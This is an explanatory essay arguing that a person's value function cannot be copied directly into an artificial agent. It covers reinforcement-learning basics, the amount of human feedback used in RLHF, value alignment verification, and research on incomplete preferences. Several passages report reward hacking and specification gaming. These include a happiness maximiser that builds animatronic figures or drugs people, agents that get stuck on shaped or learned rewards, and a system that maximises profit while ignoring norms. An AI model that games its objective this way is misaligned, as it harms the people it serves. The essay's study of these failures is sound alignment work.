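# Why a Person's Value Function Cannot Be Copied into an Artificial Agent

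## What a value function is and what copying it would mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act, receive rewards and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its central quantity is the value function, which assigns each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how good it is, including everything expected to follow. People seem to have something like a value function. For example, someone who thinks leaving the dishes until morning is nearly as good as doing them now is judging the value of each action, including its expected consequences.

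One way to make an artificial agent want what a person wants is direct transfer. Designers would ask the person, called the teacher, for her valuation of every action in every situation and write the answers into the agent, which would always take the action with the highest number. The agent would need no theory of ethics, and it would not need to plan, because the teacher's numbers would already account for each action's consequences. Direct transfer has several separate difficulties, and researchers have looked for the same benefits by predicting the person's evaluations, imitating her behaviour, or inferring her goals from that behaviour.

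### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment completely enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. A state-action pair is one state together with one action the agent can take in it. A policy is the rule by which an agent, or a person, chooses an action in each state.

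The reward function gives each pair a number for how good that step is, apart from what follows. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away.

The value of a pair, written Q, combines these through the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + discount × expected best Q in the next state

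The value of doing *a* in state *s* is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over the states the agent might reach next. The equation defines each value in terms of later values, so in a task that ends, one can calculate them by starting at the end and working backwards.

In a simple example, a kitchen has one dirty cup, which is either on the table or in the sink. When the cup is on the table, the person can carry it to the sink or wait. When it is in the sink, she can wash it, wait, or ask someone else to wash it. Washing it herself ends the task with a reward of 10, and asking ends it with a reward of 8. A broken cup would end it with a reward of −10, though this person never breaks one. Everything else earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

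| State | Action | Reward for the step | Best value afterwards | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | Wash | 10 | none, the task ends | 10 |
| Sink | Wait | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sink | Ask | 8 | none, the task ends | 8 |
| Table | Carry to sink | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Table | Wait | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |

Washing and asking end the task, so their values equal their rewards. Waiting at the sink earns nothing and lets the person wash at the next step, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Carrying the cup to the sink has a value of 9 for the same reason. After waiting at the table, her best option is worth 9, so the value of waiting there is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

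All five pairs have a value, but only two earn any reward. In larger tasks, the value function becomes far more complex than the reward function. Van Roy gives the example of chess, where the reward function is simply 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for every other. The value function would have to score every position by the result that best play from it would lead to.

An agent can fail at its task if its designer confuses value with reward. If someone copies the 9 for waiting at the sink into the agent's reward, an agent that waits forever collects 9, then 8.1, then 7.29 and so on, for a total of 90. Washing the cup earns only 10, so the agent never washes it. Van Roy presents a three-state example in which a much smaller error causes the same kind of failure. An agent must pass through a costly intermediate state to reach a rare and large reward, and a designer includes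 a little of the value of what follows in the intermediate state's reward. If the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach, the agent stays in the intermediate state permanently and earns the worst average reward possible in the example.

People do not always take the action they value most, and the logit choice rule is a common way of describing how they stray. It makes the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Between two options, only the difference in value counts:

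probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(a) − Q(b)))

With no difference the odds are even. If the person at the sink can only wash (10) or ask (8), the difference is 2 and she washes 88% of the time. With waiting (9) on offer as well, the shares come to about 67% for washing, 24% for waiting and 9% for asking. Van Roy applies the same rule to choices between whole stretches of behaviour, scoring each stretch by the sum of its rewards. Adding 5 to every value leaves the probabilities as they were, whereas doubling every value pushes the 88% up to 98%, so under this rule the size of the numbers carries information about how reliably a person chooses. (The table supposes that the person acts for the best from the next step on. Somebody who slipped as often as the logit rule predicts would have slightly lower values, a difference that the example ignores.)

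### The case against direct transfer

Direct transfer works in the kitchen. The teacher gives five numbers, and the agent looks up the highest one in its current state and washes the cup. The argument against direct transfer concerns settings unlike this kitchen. It has four premises, and a critic could deny any one of them while accepting the others.

- Size: a realistic task has far more state-action pairs than any person could evaluate.
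- Gaps: for some pairs the person has no settled valuation to give.
- Contradictions: for other pairs the person gives valuations that no single value function can hold together.
- Change of agent: a valuation that is right for the person can be wrong for the agent that receives it.

The size premise is about how much time the teacher needs. If the number of pairs is finite, more time or more helpers would shrink the problem. But Van Roy points out that a complex domain may have infinitely many states. No list could then be complete, though a compact rule might still cover them all.

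The other premises concern what is possible in principle. If the teacher has no valuation of some pair, a longer interview will not uncover one. It may lead her to form one, but then the interview has created the valuation rather than copied it. Similarly, if her answers contradict each other, she could revise them until they agree. The result might be an excellent guide for a machine, but it would be a new set of valuations rather than a copy of her original ones.

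The premise about the change of agent would hold even if the teacher had rated everything and never contradicted herself. Her 9 for waiting at the sink depends on how soon she will start washing. If the agent takes three times as long over every step, and her patience sets the standard, it should discount each step by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Waiting is then worth 7.3, which is less than the 8 for asking. Her table ranks waiting above asking, which is wrong for this agent even though nobody made a mistake in giving or copying the ranking.

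Any one of these four problems rules out an exact and usable copy. A rough copy may still be useful, and a defender of direct transfer can fairly reply that engineers seldom need exact copies. How much that reply weakens the argument depends on how large the gaps are, how often the contradictions matter, and how far the agent differs from its teacher.

### Where the argument comes from

No single work seems to set out all four premises, so the argument has to draw on several. The oldest part comes from work on backgammon that was unrelated to AI safety.

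Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, tried something close to direct transfer. They trained a neural network on 3,202 positions, out of an estimated 10^20 possible ones, in which Tesauro, a strong player, had scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. These scores measured the relative strength of a move, which people find more natural to judge, and were not values in the Bellman sense. Tesauro and Sejnowski had considered training the network on the absolute value of a position, such as the expected payoff at the end of the game, but decided against it because people find such numbers very hard to assign. Most moves still had no score, since no expert could comment on every legal one, so the network learned partly from invented scores. In an earlier account of the project, *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*,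 Tesauro and Sejnowski explain that training skipped the unscored moves most of the time and otherwise gave them a random score between −65 and +35, on the reasoning that a move the expert had passed over was probably a poor one. Without this noise the network won about 45% of its games against a commercial program, while the best network won nearly 60%.

*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* gives two reasons why Tesauro then gave up on scores. First, scoring every alternative would take far too long, because the network also needs to see the many moves too bad for an expert to consider. Second, experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores, which are "alien to the expert's way of thinking about the problem". The first reason is the size premise. The second is close to the premise about gaps, since it denies that the expert already has the numbers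 in his head. Tesauro also worried about contradictions, but in the network, whose comparisons might run in a circle, and not in the expert.

His alternative was to record 400 games in which he played both sides and to train the network to prefer each move he made over the moves he rejected. On the largest and hardest class of test positions, the new network picked his move 65% of the time, against 58% for a network of the older design. Both networks in that test learned from the same recorded moves, so the gain reflects the training method rather than the quality of an expert's ratings, and it is weaker evidence against copying scores than it may seem. To keep the network from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, Tesauro built it from two matching halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, and numbers always have a consistent order. The network therefore learned a value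 function from the expert's choices, though he had never stated one.

Later work on value learning, the project of building machines that learn what people value, mostly criticizes the short formula that is supposed to sum up what people want, rather than the long table. The closest it comes to discussing the table is a remark in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, Bostrom thinks it is impossible to list all possible worlds and give each one a value.

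In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that nobody can directly specify the goals that people care about. He considers the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, then build a powerful one that brings about as much of it as possible. Soares replies that the powerful system would score highest by making vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The goal counts happy-looking objects but does not specify their size or moral worth, so the system can push both to extremes. Forbidding the figures would not help much, because the system would still be maximising the same count and would switch to the nearest permitted method, such as drugging people. Designers also cannot foresee every such method. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm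 meant to evolve an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

A copied value function would escape some of this, since any teacher asked to rate a world full of grinning puppets would rate it very low. But Soares doubts that anybody would think to ask. He finds it entirely plausible that the designer of a machine that learns from labelled outcomes would leave the puppets out of the training data because their worthlessness is too obvious to mention. The size premise therefore matters for more than the hours of work involved, because the pairs a teacher leaves out may be the ones a powerful optimiser seeks out.

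Soares gives a second reason for the premise about the change of agent. Programmers who want a machine to make diamond might label outcomes by counting suitably bonded carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a nuclear model of physics, with protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic entity called an atom, the labels may no longer refer to anything in its model of the world. Similarly, even an accurate rating for "cup in the sink" is useless to an agent that cannot tell which of its own states the phrase refers to.

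Soares notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw in his early suggestion. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn those values statistically. He contrasts future systems with the self-driving cars of the time. Engineers could specify how such a car should treat a cyclist because their own model of the world included everything in the car's model of its surroundings. Hibbard expects future systems to learn models of society that no human mind can follow, so nobody will be able to write the safeguards in beforehand. He imagines a chief executive who tells such a system to maximise profits. Most human employees would balance that order against norms like "do not steal", but the machine will follow those norms only if its instructions include them.

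Hibbard accepts value functions in principle, arguing that a utility function, which ranks outcomes by number, can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He adds that preferences without these properties do not support the choice of a most preferred outcome. The premises about gaps and contradictions matter here because a gap makes preferences incomplete and a circle of preferences makes them intransitive. Hibbard would get the numbers by having the machine question modelled humans, which removes the interview but still requires complete and transitive preferences.

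*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) also starts from the premise that human values are too complex to formalise easily by hand, and proposes estimating them from behaviour. According to *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of safety researchers' writing on human values, the method searches for the simplest pair of computer programs that would together produce a person's observed actions. One program encodes the person's reward function, and the other encodes the person as an agent pursuing it. The approach is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It also addresses a weakness Sezener sees in Hibbard's scheme, which is that what a modelled human claims to value may differ from what that human does value.

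Here the agent copies rewards instead of values. The magazine The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, as calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They were comparing it with a policy, but in the kitchen example rewards also transfer better than values. The slow agent can use the rewards of 10, 8 and −10 unchanged and work out for itself that asking is better than waiting.

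Turchin and Denkenberger object that nobody can compute the search Sezener's proposal calls for, and that the proposal assumes both programs are simple. They also object that it treats behaviour as the only evidence of what a person values, although some behaviour is unconscious, that it equates values with a reward function, and that it ignores contradictions within the person. The last objection matters because it is also one of the premises against direct transfer, and it still applies when observed behaviour replaces stated valuations.

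De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, adds that people care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine that learns from behaviour must predict most of a person's values from a small sample. He is optimistic that it could, arguing that human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others, and that a machine that grasped this structure could infer values from values. If he is right, the size premise is much weaker, because a teacher's ratings of a few pairs would determine the ratings of many more. It is harder to decide whether this also closes the gaps, because that depends on whether a valuation that follows from a person's other values is already hers before she has considered it.

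## How many evaluations a person would have to give

The one-cup kitchen takes five evaluations, but many more things could matter in a real kitchen, such as whether the tap is running, whether the floor is wet, or whether a child is in the room. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe the kitchen completely. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. If the agent can take 10 actions in each state, the teacher has 10,485,760 state-action pairs to evaluate. At five seconds each, she would need about 1,820 eight-hour days, or five years of working every day.

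A 21st feature would bring this to ten years. Thirty features would take her more than 5,000 years, while ten would take about 14 hours. Some combinations are impossible, such as a cup being on the table and in the sink at once. But even if the designers could cross out 99% of the states, adding seven features would more than cancel the reduction. With 1,820 people sharing the work, the 20-feature list could be finished in a day, but the agent would then have a mixture of their valuations instead of a copy of one person's.

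Yes-or-no features are a simplification. Water temperature varies continuously, so no finite list can include every temperature. Designers could round it to 100 levels, which multiplies the number of pairs by 100. Recording a cup's position on a one-metre-square table to the nearest centimetre multiplies it by about 10,000. The designers would also have to choose the rounding before they know which differences the teacher cares about, and one centimetre can determine whether a cup at the table's edge falls.

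The same obstacle is part of the case for reinforcement learning. Li (2024) notes in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* that designers could train an agent directly on labelled examples if they knew the right reward signal for every action, but that listing every action and its signal is often impractical.

A table that takes a very large number of evaluations to fill might still be worth making if many agents could use it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that reusing an expert's value function across similar tasks could reduce the feedback that people have to give. They also found few studies of agents that use a human-made value function, too few to compare the approach with other uses of human feedback.

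### Fitting a rule to a few answers

The strongest reply to the counting argument is that nobody needs the full table. Designers can collect a few evaluations and fit a function that supplies the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the simplest version, in which the value of an action is a weighted sum of features:

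Q(s, a) = constant for a + sum of a's weights for the features present in s

With 20 features and 10 actions, this rule has 200 weights and 10 constants, so 210 numbers replace more than 10 million. If the teacher's answers were exact, 210 of them would be enough. For each action, she would evaluate one state with every feature absent to get the constant, and 20 states with one feature present in each to get the weights. This would take 17.5 minutes. In practice her answers would vary a little, so the designers would ask more questions to average out the errors. But a 21st feature would add only ten weights, or less than a minute's work, instead of doubling the number of evaluations.

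The reduction in evaluations depends on assuming that each feature changes an action's value by a fixed amount, whatever else is true. The designers must also have included every feature that matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Features* calls finding adequate features a difficult engineering problem, even though the linear rule often works well.

The assumption fails when two features interact. Suppose the teacher gives a 10 to washing a china cup in warm water, a china cup in boiling water, and a thin glass in warm water. The linear rule then gives both "boiling water" and "thin glass" a weight of zero, so it predicts a 10 for washing a thin glass in boiling water. The correct value is −10, because the glass cracks. Since waiting is worth 9 and asking 8, the agent washes the glass and breaks it.

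The rule is still wrong after the teacher evaluates the missing case. The linear rule closest to all four answers (by least squares, the usual measure) predicts 15 for china in warm water, 5 for china in boiling water, 5 for glass in warm water and −5 for glass in boiling water. Every prediction is now off by 5, and the agent would ask for help rather than wash a china cup in boiling water. The designers need an extra weight, here −20, that applies only when both features are present.

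If they do not know which features interact, they could add a weight for every pair of features, then for every group of three, and so on:

| Rule | Numbers to find | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 210 | 17.5 minutes |
| Adding pairs of features | 2,110 | 2.9 hours |
| Adding groups of three | 13,510 | 18.8 hours |
| All combinations | 10,485,760 | 1,820 eight-hour days |

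The last row is the full table again. Between the extremes, designers can take less of the teacher's time by assuming that her values are simpler. Van Roy describes the same trade-off for learned rewards, where a table has one adjustable number for each state-action pair and a more constrained function needs less data and computation. Designers who use a neural network don't have to list the interactions, because the network can form combinations of features during training, but it still needs evidence about them. If no training example puts thin glass in boiling water, the network's prediction for that case depends on its design and its other examples, and the teacher might not agree with it.

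### How much feedback trained systems have used

Experiments show how far fitting can reduce the number of evaluations a person must give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents from comparisons. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward while the person continued to compare clips.

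With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of seven Atari video games, but on Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. People took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so five seconds is a realistic estimate for a quick judgment.

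In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments; the abstract of the conference version gives about 0.1%. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They saw little reason to reduce the share that people judged much further.

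These numbers weaken the size premise, though each is for one narrow goal that a sentence or two could describe, and the human-feedback results in robotics came from a single run per task. The agents also learned a reward function from the comparisons, not values, and then found out what led to reward through a great deal of simulated practice. A teacher who supplied values directly would have to work out what leads to reward herself. Asking her about one moment at a time would also be inefficient. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required many more comparisons than short clips to reach the same performance.

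Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do a wider range of tasks, and developers have used much more feedback to train them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that, after some exclusions, Stiennon and colleagues' data on summaries, most of them of Reddit posts, contains 92,842 training comparisons and another 84,625 used mainly for evaluation. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports 160,800 comparisons in the training portion of Anthropic-HH, another widely used collection.

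Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million after checking them. They used these to train reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. A person judging all 26 million at five seconds each would need about 4,500 eight-hour days, more than twice as long as the kitchen table would take. Instead, people and language models shared the labelling of about a million comparisons in a first stage. Language models and the reward models from that stage then labelled the rest without human input.

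Liu and colleagues also tested how much the human work contributed. In one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting model. Annotators improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidance, search engines and AI assistants. So although five seconds may be enough to judge a clip of a simulated robot, an answer that needs checking may take far longer to judge.

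Some judgments take much longer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a project in which 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with at least three experts on each comparison. If each expert took 20 minutes to read both reports, one label would take at least an hour of expert time, 720 times as long as the kitchen example allows. One label may also combine several people's judgments. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has four judgments for every comparison, from a pool of 227 annotators. About 26% of the judgments in the version used there were ties, which the experiments ignored.

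Developers can use fewer comparisons if they choose them well. In one experiment from *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, researchers used a statistical method to pick 175 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 prompts. A small language model trained on these gained more reward, for the same amount of change from its starting point, than one trained on the first 175 in the pool. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 55,000 comparisons from a public pool of about 109,000. The 55,000 included 5,000 borderline cases that an earlier version of the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

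Some labels need no human judge. One source of the *RightDiff* pool consists of computer programs into which its makers deliberately inserted bugs, so they knew that the corrected version was better. Developers also use AI systems as judges. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a large language model wrote a structured evaluation of each comparison, and the researchers discarded every case where its verdict contradicted the existing label. This gave them detailed explanations without human writers, but they still needed the existing labels to decide which explanations to keep.

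An AI judge can also reach different verdicts from the people it replaces. In a check on 150 pairs of answers reported in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four AI judges gave the most common verdict on 95 pairs, while a majority of three non-expert people gave it on 76, so the two panels must have disagreed on at least 19. The people also differed among themselves, giving that verdict on 68, 77 and 82 pairs, but none gave it as often as the AI majority. AI feedback makes evaluations easier to produce, but each one still needs some link to human judgment to count as evidence of what a person values.

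### Testing an agent against a known reward function

Checking an agent's values can take far fewer questions than teaching them. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) studies how a person could give an agent something like a driving test for its values. In the paper, an agent is exactly aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy does as well under the person's reward function as the best possible policy would. A looser definition lets the agent's policy fall short by up to a chosen amount.

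The main proof assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always takes an action with the highest value under its own reward function. It also assumes that the person and the agent both compute reward as a weighted sum of the same features. The tester starts with the person's reward function and works out which actions are best in each state. Each comparison between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them.

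In the one-cup kitchen, the test needs only two comparisons: washing the cup against asking someone else to do it, and washing now against washing one step later. Let *w* be the agent's reward for washing the cup and *v* its reward for getting someone else to wash it. The teacher's rewards are 10 and 8, so her best policy is to carry the cup to the sink and wash it. An agent at the sink ranks washing above asking if *w* is greater than *v*. It ranks washing now above waiting one step if *w* is greater than 0.9*w*, which is true whenever *w* is positive. A positive *w* also makes the agent carry the cup from the table without delay. An agent with rewards of 3 and 1 therefore passes, because it behaves as the teacher would want even though its rewards differ from hers.

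Brown and colleagues found a similar result on a small grid representing an island, where the reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two comparisons between routes were enough to verify any rational agent. The tester can also ask for the agent's values as numbers. If the reward function has 20 features and each action has only one possible result, at most 40 of these numbers reveal all the agent's reward weights. If the tester can only watch what the agent does, exact verification is impossible, because an agent that chose well once might choose differently the next time it is in the same state.

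Passing the test proves alignment only in the environment for which the tester wrote it. No action in the one-cup kitchen can break a cup, so an agent that gives broken cups a reward of 100 would still pass both comparisons. The same agent would be dangerous in a kitchen with boiling water and thin glasses. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can cover every environment with the same states and reward function, but their proof assumes the tester can build any test environment and see the agent's whole policy in it. In the kitchen with 20 features, one such query shows what the agent does in more than a million states.

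The test also requires a person who can already state her reward function, because every inequality comes from that function. She could then give the function to an agent directly, though the test would still be useful for checking agents that other people had trained. Someone who cannot write down her reward function must first reveal it through comparisons, and a short test does not remove that work. Brown and colleagues tried this in a driving simulation with a synthetic person whose reward function they knew. The best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them had only six questions, but the researchers had chosen those six from 100 comparisons that the synthetic person had already answered. In a small pilot with real people's answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

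### States that no evaluation covers

If a teacher's values follow a simple pattern, the number of state-action pairs hardly affects how many evaluations she must give. The difficulty is with states where her values can't be inferred from her other answers. Suppose that thin glass and boiling water occur together in one situation out of 10,000. A teacher who judges 5,500 randomly chosen situations, the same as the number of comparisons used for an Atari game, has a 58% chance of never meeting that combination. The fitted rule may be right in almost every situation and still choose the worst action when thin glass and boiling water occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the choice of which answers to compare determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

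Training can widen the gap, because an agent that improves reaches new states. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated human judgments, with all the comparisons taken from the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The learned reward function had captured only part of the goal. Direct transfer has the same weakness, since the teacher gives all her evaluations before the agent begins to act.

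One remedy is to keep asking the person for evaluations as the agent learns. Van Roy argues that in complex environments nobody can gather enough data in advance, and that an agent should ask for guidance when uncertainty about reward creates a large risk. The agent must then recognise the states in which it is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called the method crude and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random. Predictors trained on similar answers can also agree and all be wrong, and the method then doesn't select those clips for a person to evaluate.

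Statistics from other people can fill some gaps. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Spotify, which uses other listeners' choices to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. This works less well when a valuation depends on personal circumstances, and it fails for events that have never happened to anyone. He adds that the problem grows with the agent's abilities. A program that picks the next song only needs to predict musical tastes, whereas a very capable agent could bring about outcomes that no person has ever had a reason to evaluate.

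De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring new values from the reasons behind old ones. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger react to one, because people value their health and a scorpion threatens it. An agent that knows the teacher dislikes broken cups, and that boiling water can crack thin glass, likewise does not need her to evaluate pouring boiling water into a thin glass cup. It does need an accurate model of what boiling water does to glass. He expects the method to work for unprecedented catastrophes too, since they would damage things that people plainly value.

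A teacher's earlier evaluations help less when her values conflict in a new state. Suppose a new device can mend a cracked cup that belonged to her grandmother, but only by replacing most of the original china. She values whole cups and she values this particular cup, and none of her earlier evaluations shows which value should count for more.

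## Choices on which a person has no settled valuation

Suppose the designers ask the cup's owner whether the device should mend it, and she cannot say. She may never have thought about such a device, in which case reading a description for a few minutes may be enough for her to decide. She may be unsure of the facts, such as how much of her grandmother's china would survive, in which case somebody can find out and tell her. Or she may know everything relevant, have thought about it for a week, and still have no preference between the mended cup and the cracked one, yet not think them equally good.

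If a person has not considered a case, designers can ask her about it, though she may form her valuation on the spot. If the facts are uncertain, she can rate each possible result, and the agent can weight her ratings by probability, as the Bellman equation already does. But if she has finished thinking and still has no ranking of the options, designers have no valuation to copy.

Most economic theory assumes that people have a settled valuation of every choice. Under its completeness axiom, which Hibbard's argument relied on, a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A value function always satisfies this axiom, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Designers who give every state-action pair a single number therefore assume completeness, whether or not they mean to.

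The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to the completeness axiom in 1962. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) quotes a passage in which he grants that other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but finds completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose. Someone who cannot rank two careers doesn't seem to have made a mistake, whereas someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has some reason to think again.

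The completeness axiom is convenient because it lets researchers infer preferences directly from choices, as *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) explains. If completeness holds, a person who picks *x* over *y* must find *x* at least as good. Without that assumption, the person may have picked *x* only because she had to pick something.

### Why a gap is not a tie

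The small-improvement argument is the usual way to show that a person who prefers neither of two options need not be indifferent between them. Suppose someone is choosing between life as a tax accountant and life as a lumberjack.

1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. The accountancy firm adds $100 a year to its offer, and she prefers the new offer to the old one.
3. If the two careers had been equally good in her eyes, the new offer would now beat forestry, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.
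4. The $100 does not settle the matter, and she still prefers neither career.
5. So the careers were not equally good in her eyes to begin with.

A sceptic would probably object to step 3 that she may have a ranking but be unable to detect small differences in value. She easily detects this difference when she compares the two accountancy offers, so the sceptic has to add that comparisons between unlike things are less precise than comparisons between like things. That is plausible, but it means that she cannot report her ranking even if she has one.

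Forcing her to give numbers creates preferences that she does not hold. If she scores both careers at 5, the better-paid accountancy job gets perhaps 5.1, and an agent that takes the highest number chooses it every time. No other score for forestry solves this, because any score above 5 ranks it over the original accountancy job, any score of 5 or below ranks it under the better-paid one, and she holds neither preference. If she scores mending her grandmother's cup and leaving it cracked at 5 each, the agent will mend it, replacing most of the original china, as soon as the device offers a slightly brighter glaze.

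For a single choice, a defender of scores could fairly reply that the agent has to pick something, and that the person has no complaint if it picks accountancy. But the agent will also use the number in other decisions, where it will give up as much as 0.1 of value to secure the accountancy job and has no reason to ask her first.

The example of the two careers comes from *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft in which Chang (2025) argues that two options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par differ greatly in kind, and each is better in some respects, but overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value, as two very different essays might both deserve a B. Chang holds that such options are still comparable, so a person can choose between them for good reasons.

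Chang defends this view against two rivals. One is that hard cases come from ignorance, where one career is better but the person doesn't know which. She replies with the example of someone who tastes two teas and finds that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one would not make it taste better than the other. Nobody knows more than the taster about how the teas taste to her, so no missing fact could explain her answer. The example shows at most that some hard cases don't come from ignorance. Chang accepts that such cases tend to be trivial, and a person choosing a career, unlike the taster, never knows how both options would have turned out.

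The other rival view is that "better" is vague, as "bus" is vague when a picture shows something only partly like a bus. Chang replies that people can decide whether a borderline case counts as a bus by stipulating a definition or flipping a coin, but that nobody should decide a child's foster placement that way. Her reply assumes that an arbitrary definition is always acceptable for a vague word. A defender of the vagueness view could deny this when a child's future depends on the definition.

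Whichever side of the dispute is right, the person has no number to give the designers now. The dispute matters for direct transfer mainly because it affects what the designers might do next. If she is ignorant of the correct number, more investigation might find it. If "better" is vague, a range of numbers may be equally acceptable. If the options are on a par, no single number is correct.

### Telling indecision from indifference

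Experiments on whether preferences are complete must distinguish people who cannot rank two options from people who think them equal, since both may pick either one. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006), participants chose between lotteries and sure amounts of money, and could postpone some choices until a later session at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay. Some participants did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl object that this conclusion needs a further assumption linking incomplete preferences to a wish for flexibility. People might pay to keep their options open for other reasons, such as expecting their tastes to change.

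Cettolin and Riedl's experiment resembles the small-improvement argument. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour. One urn had a known mixture, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. The other had an unknown mixture that stayed the same. Participants could also state that they were indifferent, and a random device then picked the urn for them.

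Someone who thinks the unknown urn gives a 45% chance of winning should be indifferent only when the known urn has 45 winning balls. A person who says she is indifferent at 40, 45 and 50 balls is in the same position as the person choosing a career, because the known urn has improved twice and she still doesn't rank it above or below the unknown one.

Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% chose the indifference option at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win, but including them gave similar results. They then replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90% of participants chose the indifference option at most once. This suggests that carelessness about small differences did not cause the earlier pattern.

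Some people like to let chance decide, which also explains part of the pattern. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version of the work, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to distinguish this preference from incomplete preferences. Roughly half of the participants made choices that did not fit the standard models. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest made choices that fitted both explanations. If those shares apply to everybody, only about a quarter of participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences.

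The urn experiment also does not test indecision about what one wants, which is the kind that matters most for copying values. All the participants presumably wanted the €15, but they had no settled belief about the unknown urn, so their indecision came from missing facts. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) formally distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes.

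*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) offers better evidence about tastes. Participants ranked gambles for money and could leave some unranked. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and based payment on that estimate, not on individual choices. About 40% of participants expressed some incompleteness, though infrequently. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the chances as among those with imprecise ones, and did not become much rarer or more common when the chances were known. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute it more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs. When they forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals, so a designer who insists on an answer may get a less reliable one.

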